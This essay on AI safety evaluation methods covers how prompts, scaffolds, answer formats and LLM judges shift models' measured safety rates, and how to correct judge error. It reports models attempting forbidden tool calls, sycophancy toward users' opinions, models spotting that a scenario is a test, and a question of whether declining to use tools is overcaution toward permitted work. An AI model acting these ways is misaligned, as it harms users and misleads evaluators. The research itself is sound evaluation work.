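| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 5.3-fold |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 8.5-fold |

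The percentages are safe rates, and the last column is calculated from them. Claude was safest under all three prompts, but the order of the other models changed. GPT-5.2 was 35 percentage points safer than DeepSeek under the safety prompt and 34 points less safe under the tool-encouraging one. Averaged over the three prompts, the two models differed by only about 4 points.

DeepSeek was the only model that became safer when told to use tools more. The immediate reason is that it used them less. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per interaction to 1.8, and the share of interactions with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain the drop. They tested only one wording per condition, so they could not rule out an odd reaction to that particular text.

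Claude's safe rate varied by the fewest percentage points across the prompts, and Cartagena and Teixeira take this to suggest that its safety is "largely training-intrinsic", while much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt. The inference is weak because Claude started at 80% and could gain at most 20 points from the safety prompt, while GPT-5.2 could gain up to 69. Claude's range is the third largest of the six models when measured in odds, and the largest when measured as a ratio of failure rates. Claude failed about five times as often under the tool-encouraging prompt as under the safety prompt, compared with about three times for GPT-5.2. The experiment also varied only the prompts, and a developer would have to vary the training to learn what it contributes.

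Much of Claude's lead comes from not calling tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of interactions. Among interactions with at least one call, its safe rate was 24%, 33% and 24% under the neutral, safety and tool-encouraging prompts, while the other models' rates were between 11% and 22%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about which calls to make. But whether to call a tool is part of the model's response, so leaving out interactions without calls may remove cases where Claude declined a request because it was harmful. To distinguish caution from a general reluctance to call tools, an evaluator would also need to know how often each model completes permitted work. The study's control scenarios included requests for permitted data, but the researchers used them to count false alarms.

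How much a prompt changes a model's safety also depends on which behaviour the evaluator scores. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 ended 266 interactions with a refusal, but it had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. Some of these models may have fetched the data, recognised it as private and then declined to share it, but an evaluator who read only the text would have counted all these cases as safe. Under the neutral prompt, blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of private data in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted such calls.

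### Six models inside four kinds of software

A scaffold is software that wraps a model in extra steps, each with its own prompts. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change safety scores, using 60,112 evaluations of six models. Each model answered the same questions in four ways:

- directly, in a single call
- in a loop that let it reason and use simple tools (ReAct)
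- with a second copy of the model criticising its draft (multi-agent)
- by splitting the question into sub-questions, answering each separately and combining the answers (map-reduce)

The questions came from tests of social bias, common misconceptions, appropriate refusal and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinions. The design was fully crossed, except that Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results because an older Gemini model had answered those requests.

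Pooled over models and tests, 75.9% of responses to direct calls were safe. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered that rate by about 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3, so only map-reduce looks harmful. On the sycophancy test, however, even map-reduce looks harmless on average, although individual models changed a lot. The table gives the share of responses that resisted the user's opinion.

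| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
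| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so, but Opus still scored slightly higher than Llama 4. Opus fell from first place to third, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral, neither of which gained more than about 3 points. Mistral also overtook DeepSeek, but its leads over Opus and DeepSeek are small enough to be due to chance. Large shifts in opposite directions therefore do not always reverse the order of two models, so an evaluator has to compare the rates themselves.

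The sub-questions may explain part of this. Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of the items, and Opus resisted only 18.7% of the time on those items, compared with 46.0% on the rest. Llama 4's sub-questions did so in a quarter of items, and Llama 4 resisted 12.4% of the time on those and 35.8% on the rest. These are only associations, because each model's own output determined which group an item fell into.

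On the multiple-choice tests, map-reduce also tended to drop the answer options, which reached at most 4% of the calls that handled sub-questions. Gringras reran 200 questions about bias and misconceptions with the options restored and an instruction to consider them. This recovered 91% of Opus's loss, 40% of GPT-5.2's and none of Llama 4's, so the effect of the remedy also depended on the model.

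Another experiment kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the review instructions. Telling the models to check aggressively for bias lowered accuracy on the bias test by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Mistral's odds of a correct answer also fell far more than Opus's, so measuring in percentage points does not explain the difference. The losses came mostly from questions whose passage gave the answer, because models more often said that it could not be determined. Telling the models to check aggressively for misconceptions instead raised accuracy on the misconceptions test, by 18.7 points for Llama 4 and 0.4 for Opus, which was already at 98.3%.

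### What the variance shares leave out

Gringras also attributed 15.1% of the variance in whether a response was safe to the choice of test and 0.5% to the type of scaffold. Scaffolds can matter despite this small share, because a 7-point drop under one of four configurations accounts for only 0.5% of the variance when the outcome is a single response marked safe or unsafe. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in this figure. For DeepSeek on the misconceptions test, the safe rate varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

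Most of the 15.1% cancels out when every model takes the same tests, so it matters less for comparing models than its size suggests. It arises because the tests' standards differ widely, with direct safe rates averaging 90.8% on bias and 33.8% on sycophancy. The interaction between model and test is the share that can change a ranking. It was 1.9%, slightly more than the 1.5% for average differences between models.

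With such interactions, an overall safety score may be a poor predictor of how models would compare on other tests. Gringras estimated its reliability with the generalizability coefficient, which was 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide partly because only five models had complete results. Without the sycophancy test, the estimate rises to 0.58, but the interval still starts at 0. The study therefore cannot establish whether an overall score is reliable. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras had put the coefficient at 0.000 and suggested that separate reporting was a mathematical necessity. The revised figures no longer support that claim.

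Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so small choices could have favoured that model. Leaving Opus out reduces the average effect of map-reduce from −7.3 to −5.6 points, but it remains clear.

### Multiple choice and open answers

Five models each answered the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats, both directly and through a scaffold that included the whole question in every call, giving a further 4,400 responses. The open-ended format raised the safe rate from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 79.3% to 85.0% on misconceptions and from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias. It lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 85.4% to 76.2%.

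The format affected some models far more than others. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2's safe rate rose from 57.1% in the first format to 60.0% in the second, while Opus's rose from 42.1% to 75.0%. GPT-5.2 therefore looks 15 points safer than Opus in the first format but 15 points less safe in the second.

This comparison is also confounded, because the scoring method changed along with the format. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones. Gringras says the gaps describe the whole procedure, not a change in the models' underlying safety. The fall on MMLU makes it unlikely that the judge was lenient about everything, but it could still have been lenient about sycophancy, or more lenient towards some models. Having the same judge score the multiple-choice answers would help separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring method.

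### When an average is enough

An average over prompts suits a decision that depends on the total number of failures, provided that the weights match real use and failures on different prompts do similar harm. A company can weight the gap between A and B by its own mix of requests to predict how many failures it would avoid by choosing A. An average also ranks two models reliably when the same one does better under every prompt. In the tool-call study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest safe rate under all three system prompts, so it has the highest average under any weighting.

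Other decisions depend on the rate in each cell. Someone using that study to choose between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek would learn little from their average safe rates of 40% and 36%. A company that writes its own system prompt would want the rates under the safety prompt, 73% for GPT-5.2 and 38% for DeepSeek. A company whose customers write the prompts would worry about the rates under the tool-encouraging prompt, 16% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for DeepSeek. A regulator who requires every permitted configuration to meet a minimum standard needs the rate in the worst cell.

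Readers given only an average cannot recover the cell rates, which would let them calculate any average they like. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a table of separate and joint effects because such a table lets readers assess an interaction on whichever scale they prefer. Gringras proposes that developers publish a similar table for each model, with a safe rate for every combination of test and configuration and no overall score.

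Cell rates are noisier than averages. With 500 responses in each of the four cells of the running example, the average gap of −6 points has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, and the interaction of −8 points has a margin of about 6. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average gap takes four times as many responses. A large table will also contain some reversals by chance. In the tool-call study, GLM-4.7's 23% and DeepSeek's 21% under the neutral prompt are too close to rank, but the reversal between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 is many times larger than the margins of error. A published table should therefore give the number of responses for each rate.

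## When the judge errs more on one model than on another

Random assignment and full crossing make the prompts comparable, but the failure rates still depend on how a judge labels the models' responses. If the judge mislabels one model's way of refusing, it will do so whichever prompts the model received. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely. Two judges, one based on fixed rules and one on GPT-4, often marked these responses as harmful but rarely made this mistake on other models.

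### From the true rate to the observed rate

A judge can miss a failure or flag a safe response. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. A real failure here is one that meets the evaluator's own definition, as a careful expert would apply it. If θ is a model's true failure rate, the judge correctly flags TPR × θ of all responses and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − θ), so

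observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. The TPRs and FPRs below follow from their figures.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

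The judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms about B, which creates a measured gap of 14 points between equally safe systems. An evaluator who checked only the judge's accuracy on each system would not detect this problem.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because most responses are then safe. In the running example, model A fails on 12% of an equal mix of prompts and model B on 18%. Suppose a judge catches 90% of both models' failures but flags 12% of A's safe responses and only 5% of B's. The observed failure rates are 21.4% for A and 20.3% for B, so A looks slightly less safe.

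### When the error cancels

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

Youden's J is TPR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on both models, J is 0.85, and the true gap of −6 points appears as −5.1, which has the right sign and nearly the right size. The ratio is distorted more, since B's failure rate is 1.5 times A's but appears to be only 1.3 times as high.

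J can also be negative. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on about 35,000 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe responses and flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. PolyGuard flagged 69% of safe responses but only 43% of unsafe ones. If it had those error rates on every model, it would tend to rank the safer of two models as less safe. The choice of judge also changes the absolute rate. For a model with a true failure rate of 20%, the judges' error rates imply an observed rate of 64% from PolyGuard and 7% from another judge, WildGuard. The error rates are approximate because the reference labels came mostly from other language models, and experts checked only a sample.

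Errors that fall on all models alike rarely change a clear ranking. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped the judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreements, and the model rankings remained stable. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias, the kind of error that produced the gap between systems A and B.

The same reasoning applies when an evaluator compares two prompts on one model. Apart from the shrinkage by J, the judge's error cancels only if the new prompt does not change how accurately the judge scores the responses.

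### Why a judge's errors differ between models

A judge may favour models from its own family. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge and checked it against GPT-4o on 150 responses. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini judge rated 26% as safe and GPT-4o rated 18%. The paper calls this kinship bias, but the difference comes from a handful of responses, and GPT-4o's verdicts are no more certain to be right than Gemini's.

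Models also fail in different ways, and some failures are harder to spot. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of models handling clinical tasks. At first the judges seemed to favour models from their own family, but the pattern disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. An unadjusted comparison would still favour the model whose failures are harder to detect, even though the judge is not biased towards it.

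*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' reliability varied with the model that wrote the response, the attack and the topic. People labeled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, so the data show many false alarms but cannot show how many failures that judge missed.

Two judges can rank the same models in opposite orders. In one attack study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

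### Rewording the judge's instructions

When a language model is the judge, the wording of its prompt can matter as much as the wording of the test. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 different prompts. The prompts varied in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

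| Model tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range over all 12 prompts | Largest range from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The ranges are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and the same role, so only the phrasing differs. The ranges in that column average 10.8 points, compared with 13.4 for all 12 prompts. DeepSeek V3's failure rate was 17.8% when the judge's system prompt included the instruction to "perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness", and 35.1% when the instruction was to "decompose and evaluate AI responses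 for harmful content at the claim level".

Rewording the judge prompt changed the gaps between models because it affected some models' rates more than others'. GPT-4.1's rate barely moved, while others more than doubled. Under one judge prompt, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both failed on 3.9% of requests, and under another they failed on 5.2% and 17.5%, respectively. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched order. Asking for one overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim assessment raised the average rates of five models and lowered MiniMax M2's. DeepSeek V3's rate was far enough above the others that it stayed the highest under all 12 prompts.

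Most of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where the failure rate varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts. It varied by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the 12 prompts left that question open. A test without copyright requests would probably have been much steadier, which may help explain why Messing found such a small effect of judge wording on a different safety benchmark. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that verdicts differ between prompts but not which prompt gives the right ones.

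Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the effect of rewording the prompts of judges that rate quality, such as whether an answer is correct or a reply is interesting. They wrote four paraphrases of each judge's original prompt, and human annotators confirmed that all the versions asked for the same task. They then had the same judge score four models under all five versions. On answers to SQuAD, a reading test, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between versions, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one dialogue task, the ranking never changed. Each task had only 100 examples per round of testing, and nearly tied models swap places easily, so a high rate of reversals does not mean that the scores moved far.

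The researchers also gave the paraphrases to ten human annotators, whose agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. None of the five judge models averaged more than 0.47 across the versions. Repeating an identical prompt produced agreement of 0.89, so ordinary randomness explains little of the disagreement.

### A safety gain that halved under a second judge

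Changing the judge can also change how much a safety measure appears to help. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that told models to list the evidence present and missing in a medical case, and not to give a firm diagnosis without enough evidence. Four models each answered 300 questions with this prompt and with a standard one. Afrasyab measured unsafe overconfidence, such as giving a definite treatment plan based on insufficient information.

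With GPT-5.4-nano, the main judge, the new prompt cut the measured failure rate from 49.3% to 24.7%, a reduction of 24.6 points. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same responses, the reduction was only 13.1 points. The two judges disagreed on 1,162 of 3,534 responses, and in all but 15 of those cases GPT-5.4-nano flagged a response that Sonnet labeled safe.

The judges also disagreed more about some models than others. GPT-5.4-nano gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a failure rate 54 points higher than Sonnet did, but for Grok 4.3 the difference was 4.7 points. Switching judges therefore changed the gap between Gemini and Grok by about 49 points, although both judges read the same answers to the same questions. In another test, which used contradictory evidence, the new prompt seemed to make Gemini worse when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and better when Sonnet was.

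Physicians who did not know the model, the prompt or the judges' verdicts mostly supported Sonnet. In a sample of 120 responses balanced across models and prompts, the majority of physicians called 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%. If real failures were that rare, even a prompt that removed them all could not have lowered the true rate by 24.7 points. In another sample, chosen to contain more unsafe responses, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six that the majority called unsafe but also flagged 45% of the safe ones. Six failures are too few to show that it rarely misses an unsafe response.

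The models did change their behaviour under the new prompt. A control prompt used the same four section headings but told the models to commit to an answer. On the same cases, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 79.8% of responses under the control prompt and 22.9% under the new prompt, so the headings alone do not explain the lower rate. The new prompt helped overall according to both judges' ratings, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

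### Correcting the rates with human labels

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier formula for θ recovers the true rate:

θ = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use with language models. The estimator gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 50% for system A and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50% for system B, so the false gap disappears.

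To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how many labels this takes. If a judge correctly classifies 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers correct, about 200 labels narrow the 95% interval to 10 points. That assumes unlimited judged responses and labels split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. Comparing two models requires a separate set of labels for each, and the interval for the gap between them is wider than the interval for either model.

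Using one set of error rates for both models requires fewer labels but can make the comparison worse. Suppose an evaluator pools systems A and B and uses the average TPR of 83% and FPR of 23% for both. The corrected rates are 38% and 62%, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. The gap grows because the correction divides the leftover difference by J, which is smaller when the judge is poor.

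Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

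A judge's error rates can also differ between prompts. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 24.7% of all responses under Afrasyab's new prompt. It would have flagged many more if it had flagged 45% of the safe ones, and using that error rate in the formula gives an impossible failure rate of −37%. Either the judge raised fewer false alarms under the new prompt, so that part of the measured gain came from a change in its errors, or the physicians' sample was unrepresentative. The human labels therefore need to come from every cell.

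With labels from every cell, the evaluator can use a method that does not divide by J. Suppose a judge flags 22% of a model's 5,000 responses. In a random sample of 200 of the 5,000, the judge flags 21% and people find 13% to be failures. The estimated failure rate is 22 − (21 − 13) = 14%. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true lead.

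Labelling takes the most work when failures are rare. In a cell with a true failure rate of 4%, an evaluator would need to label about 2,500 random responses to find 100 failures. The evaluator can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from responses the judge flagged, as long as they also label some unflagged ones and weight both groups by their true shares of the cell.

Human labels contain errors too. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings in one sample because the physician had called 88% of the responses unsafe, up from 6% in another sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

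### Blind judges and several judges

An evaluator can hide the model's name and the prompt condition from the judge and shuffle responses from different models together. The judge can then no longer use the labels, but it can still react to a response's style, which may also reveal which model wrote it. Gupta and Tanwisuth also hid the whole prompt, but some responses are harmful only as answers to a particular question, and a judge that cannot see the question will misread them.

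Combining several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they can make the same mistakes. In the study of clinical faults, the best single judge scored 0.81 on a measure of how well it distinguished faulty records from sound ones, and six judges combined scored about 0.85. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that their three versions of the judge's prompt may also share systematic errors.

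Subasic and colleagues found that when more than half of five prompt versions agreed on a verdict, it matched human scores better than an average of all five did. But on tasks with more than two possible scores, a majority agreed in only 59% of cases. Dropping the other cases could bias a comparison if one model's responses are more often ambiguous. Dropping responses that a judge refuses to assess can also bias it. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, reports that one judge's safety filter disproportionately refused to assess responses that violated those rights. Leaving them out would make whichever model produced more of them look better.

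Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each judge, along with the exact judge prompt, the number of responses without a verdict, and how they counted uncertain verdicts. When Yang and colleagues counted one judge's "disputed" verdicts as unsafe instead of safe, its TPR rose from 45% to 60% and its FPR from 7% to 15%. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model tested, and Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in J between models, with a confidence interval. If J is low or clearly differs between the models, Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claim and warns them not to pick whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

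## Tracing a failure to one feature of the wording

With crossed prompts and an accurate judge, an evaluator can establish that switching from plain to pressured prompts raises model A's failure rate from 4% to 20%. This does not show which feature of the pressured prompts is responsible. They may mention a deadline, but also be longer, use more emphatic words and say less about the rules. The usual way to find out is counterfactual prompting, which means editing one feature, leaving the rest of the prompt alone and checking whether the response changes. However, an edit meant to change one feature almost always changes others too.

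Plausible guesses about the cause are often wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) collects experiments in which an investigator edited prompts to explain a model's behaviour. Some edits changed how often the behaviour occurred by 50 percentage points or more. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. Other edits that had seemed promising enough to test made a difference of 15 points or less.

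### One edit, several changes

Adding "This is urgent!" to a prompt makes it more urgent, but also adds three words and an exclamation mark. "Please finish by noon" also conveys urgency, along with a deadline and a polite tone. Epidemiologists call a treatment that can be implemented in many ways a compound treatment, and *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives "prevention of obesity" as an example.

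*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) extends the notation of potential outcomes to treatments that have several versions. Y(a, k) is a patient's outcome under version k of treatment a. If any of three surgeons could perform an operation, a patient has three potential outcomes under surgery, one for each surgeon. Researchers can ignore the versions when all of them would give the same outcome, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. For prompts, a would be the feature, such as urgency, and k the text that expresses it.

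If the surgeons differ in skill, a randomised trial still estimates the average effect of surgery under the hospital's way of assigning surgeons. But VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a claim such as "surgery is better on average" holds only for that way of assigning them. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes a hypothetical study that finds a large effect of cycling because most of the rides were on hills. A programme with rides only on flat roads would not reproduce the effect. Similarly, an estimated effect of urgency is an average over the urgent sentences the evaluator happened to write.

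Features also tend to occur together in ordinary writing. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes a feature's isolated effect from its natural effect, which includes part of the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. For example, the natural effect of optimism includes some of the effect of positive emotion, which optimistic texts usually express as well. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the isolated effect as the average effect of changing one feature across all possible variations of the rest of the text. A company that wants to know how a model treats users in a hurry needs the natural effect, since hurried messages may also be short and blunt, but a developer who wants to know whether urgency itself causes failures needs the isolated effect.

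### Changing a patient's gender, or just a few words

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator can attribute a model's changed answers to the wrong feature of the wording. The researchers swapped every gendered word, such as "he" for "she", in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They left out questions where the patient's gender mattered clinically. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap, and on 14.1% when GPT-5.2 paraphrased part of each question instead. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), though the first figure alone would have looked like gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

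Each paraphrase had to change about the same share of the tokens as the gender swap. In one patient's description, the swap changed one token out of 58, so the matching paraphrase replaced only "somewhat" with "fairly". Without this rule, the comparison would be unfair because larger rewordings change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when they altered 60%.

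Yang and colleagues compared the two edits with a paired test. For each question i, they measured the distance d between the model's answer probabilities before and after each edit, then took the difference:

D(i) = d(original, gender swap) − d(original, paraphrase)

If the average of D is clearly above zero, the gender swap changes the model's answers more than a paraphrase does. Pairing by question helps because some questions are close calls, where almost any edit will shift the answer.

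They applied the same method to MedPerturb, an earlier dataset whose creators reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding colourful language. Testing every edit on every question, with two Llama models and five measures of change, gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after a correction for multiple testing. All 5 came from adding colourful language with the smaller model, and they involved only two of the three questions, so they amount to two findings measured in several ways.

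Comparing the edits only with repeated runs of the original prompt would have made their specific wording seem to matter more often. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the paraphrase control may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

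A sample of 100 descriptions could also miss modest effects. As a check, the researchers asked the models "Is this patient male?" and swapped the patient's gender. The smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 points more than after a paraphrase. This shows the method can detect a very large effect, but not that it would detect a modest one.

### Why flip rates miss a shift in one direction

The flip rate is the share of responses that change, regardless of direction. Suppose an evaluator tests two edits on 100 safety scenarios. The first edit flips ten responses from safe to unsafe. The second flips five in each direction. Both edits have a flip rate of 10%, but the first raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points and the second leaves it unchanged.

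A flip rate also misses changes in probability that do not change the answer. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, its most likely answer is still "yes".

Both problems matter in a test of occupational bias that Yang and colleagues ran on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen3 models to name each person's profession, then swapped the gendered words. For the larger model, a regression that accounted for the direction of the swap showed that changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance could explain. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 points more answers than a paraphrase did, which on its own suggests almost no bias. The models were usually so certain of the profession that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer.

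The same reasoning weakens another of the study's null results. DiscrimEval is a set of high-stakes decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, with the person's race, gender and age stated in the prompt. Changing the person from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly different effect from a paraphrase. But the tests compared only how far the answers moved, so they could miss a consistent preference for one group if paraphrases moved the answers just as far but in both directions.

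### Does a sentence about the goal cause rule-breaking?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether adding "Your goal matters above all else" to a system prompt makes models break rules more often. The evaluator writes four versions of the sentence, such as "Put your goal before everything else" and "Reach your goal at any cost", and pairs each with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same position, such as "Your goal appears in these instructions". The evaluator then tests both models in every scenario with each of these sentences and with no added sentence. The rates below are invented averages over the four versions.

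| | No added sentence | Neutral sentence | Goal sentence | Goal minus none | Goal minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 5% | 13% | +9 | +8 |
| Model B | 6% | 11% | 15% | +9 | +4 |

More than half of B's increase also occurs with a neutral sentence, and the effect specific to the goal sentence is twice as large for A as for B. Without the neutral sentences, the goal sentence would appear to affect both models equally. The evaluator can calculate the effect specific to the goal sentence from repeated responses, without access to the models' internal probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

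The versions may also differ in their effect. Suppose A's failure rates on the four goal sentences are 6%, 9%, 12% and 25%. Leaving out the last sentence reduces the average effect from 8 points to 4. If the four sentences are treated as a sample of all sentences of this kind, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about −5 to +21 points, so the evaluator needs to test more versions before generalising.

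The neutral sentence controls for length and position but not for emphasis. Another control sentence, "Clear formatting matters above all else", would keep the emphatic phrase and drop the goal. If it raised rule-breaking as much as the original did, the emphasis would be the more likely cause. This control is also imperfect, because it could suggest that formatting outranks the rules.

Researchers have used similar controls in other fields. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder not to see false correlations with a control reminder of about the same length. In two of the tasks, the control asked only for a clear answer that considered both groups. Both reminders changed the model's internal activity, but only the first substantially increased activity associated with causal and analytical reasoning. *Beyond Single-Attribute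 Auditing* (2026) inserted "standing" where other prompts had "White" or "Black". Across five models, "Black" raised the average score on a selection task by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of the racial label therefore did not come simply from adding a word.

An added sentence could also make a scenario look like a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), models tended to rank applicants with identical qualifications as equal. When asked about the exercise, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, even when the applicants differed only in an irrelevant attribute. The study could not establish whether the models were responding to the identical qualifications or to signs that this was a test. An evaluator could ask models what they think a scenario is for, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. On disguised versions, models chose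 "fairness test" from a fixed list 70% of the time but volunteered it only 2% of the time.

### A change of form or a change of task

Some edits change only the form of a prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes an experiment in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' moral preferences, even though the new labels gave no reason for a different moral judgement.

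The form of a prompt also affects safety tests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on harmful requests written in five forms. The share of requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one form was 1.3 to 2.2 times the share under the standard wording. Repeating the standard wording produced no new failures in the two models checked, so extra attempts alone do not explain the increase in those models. Excluding rewordings that a judge thought had changed the request's intent made almost no difference.

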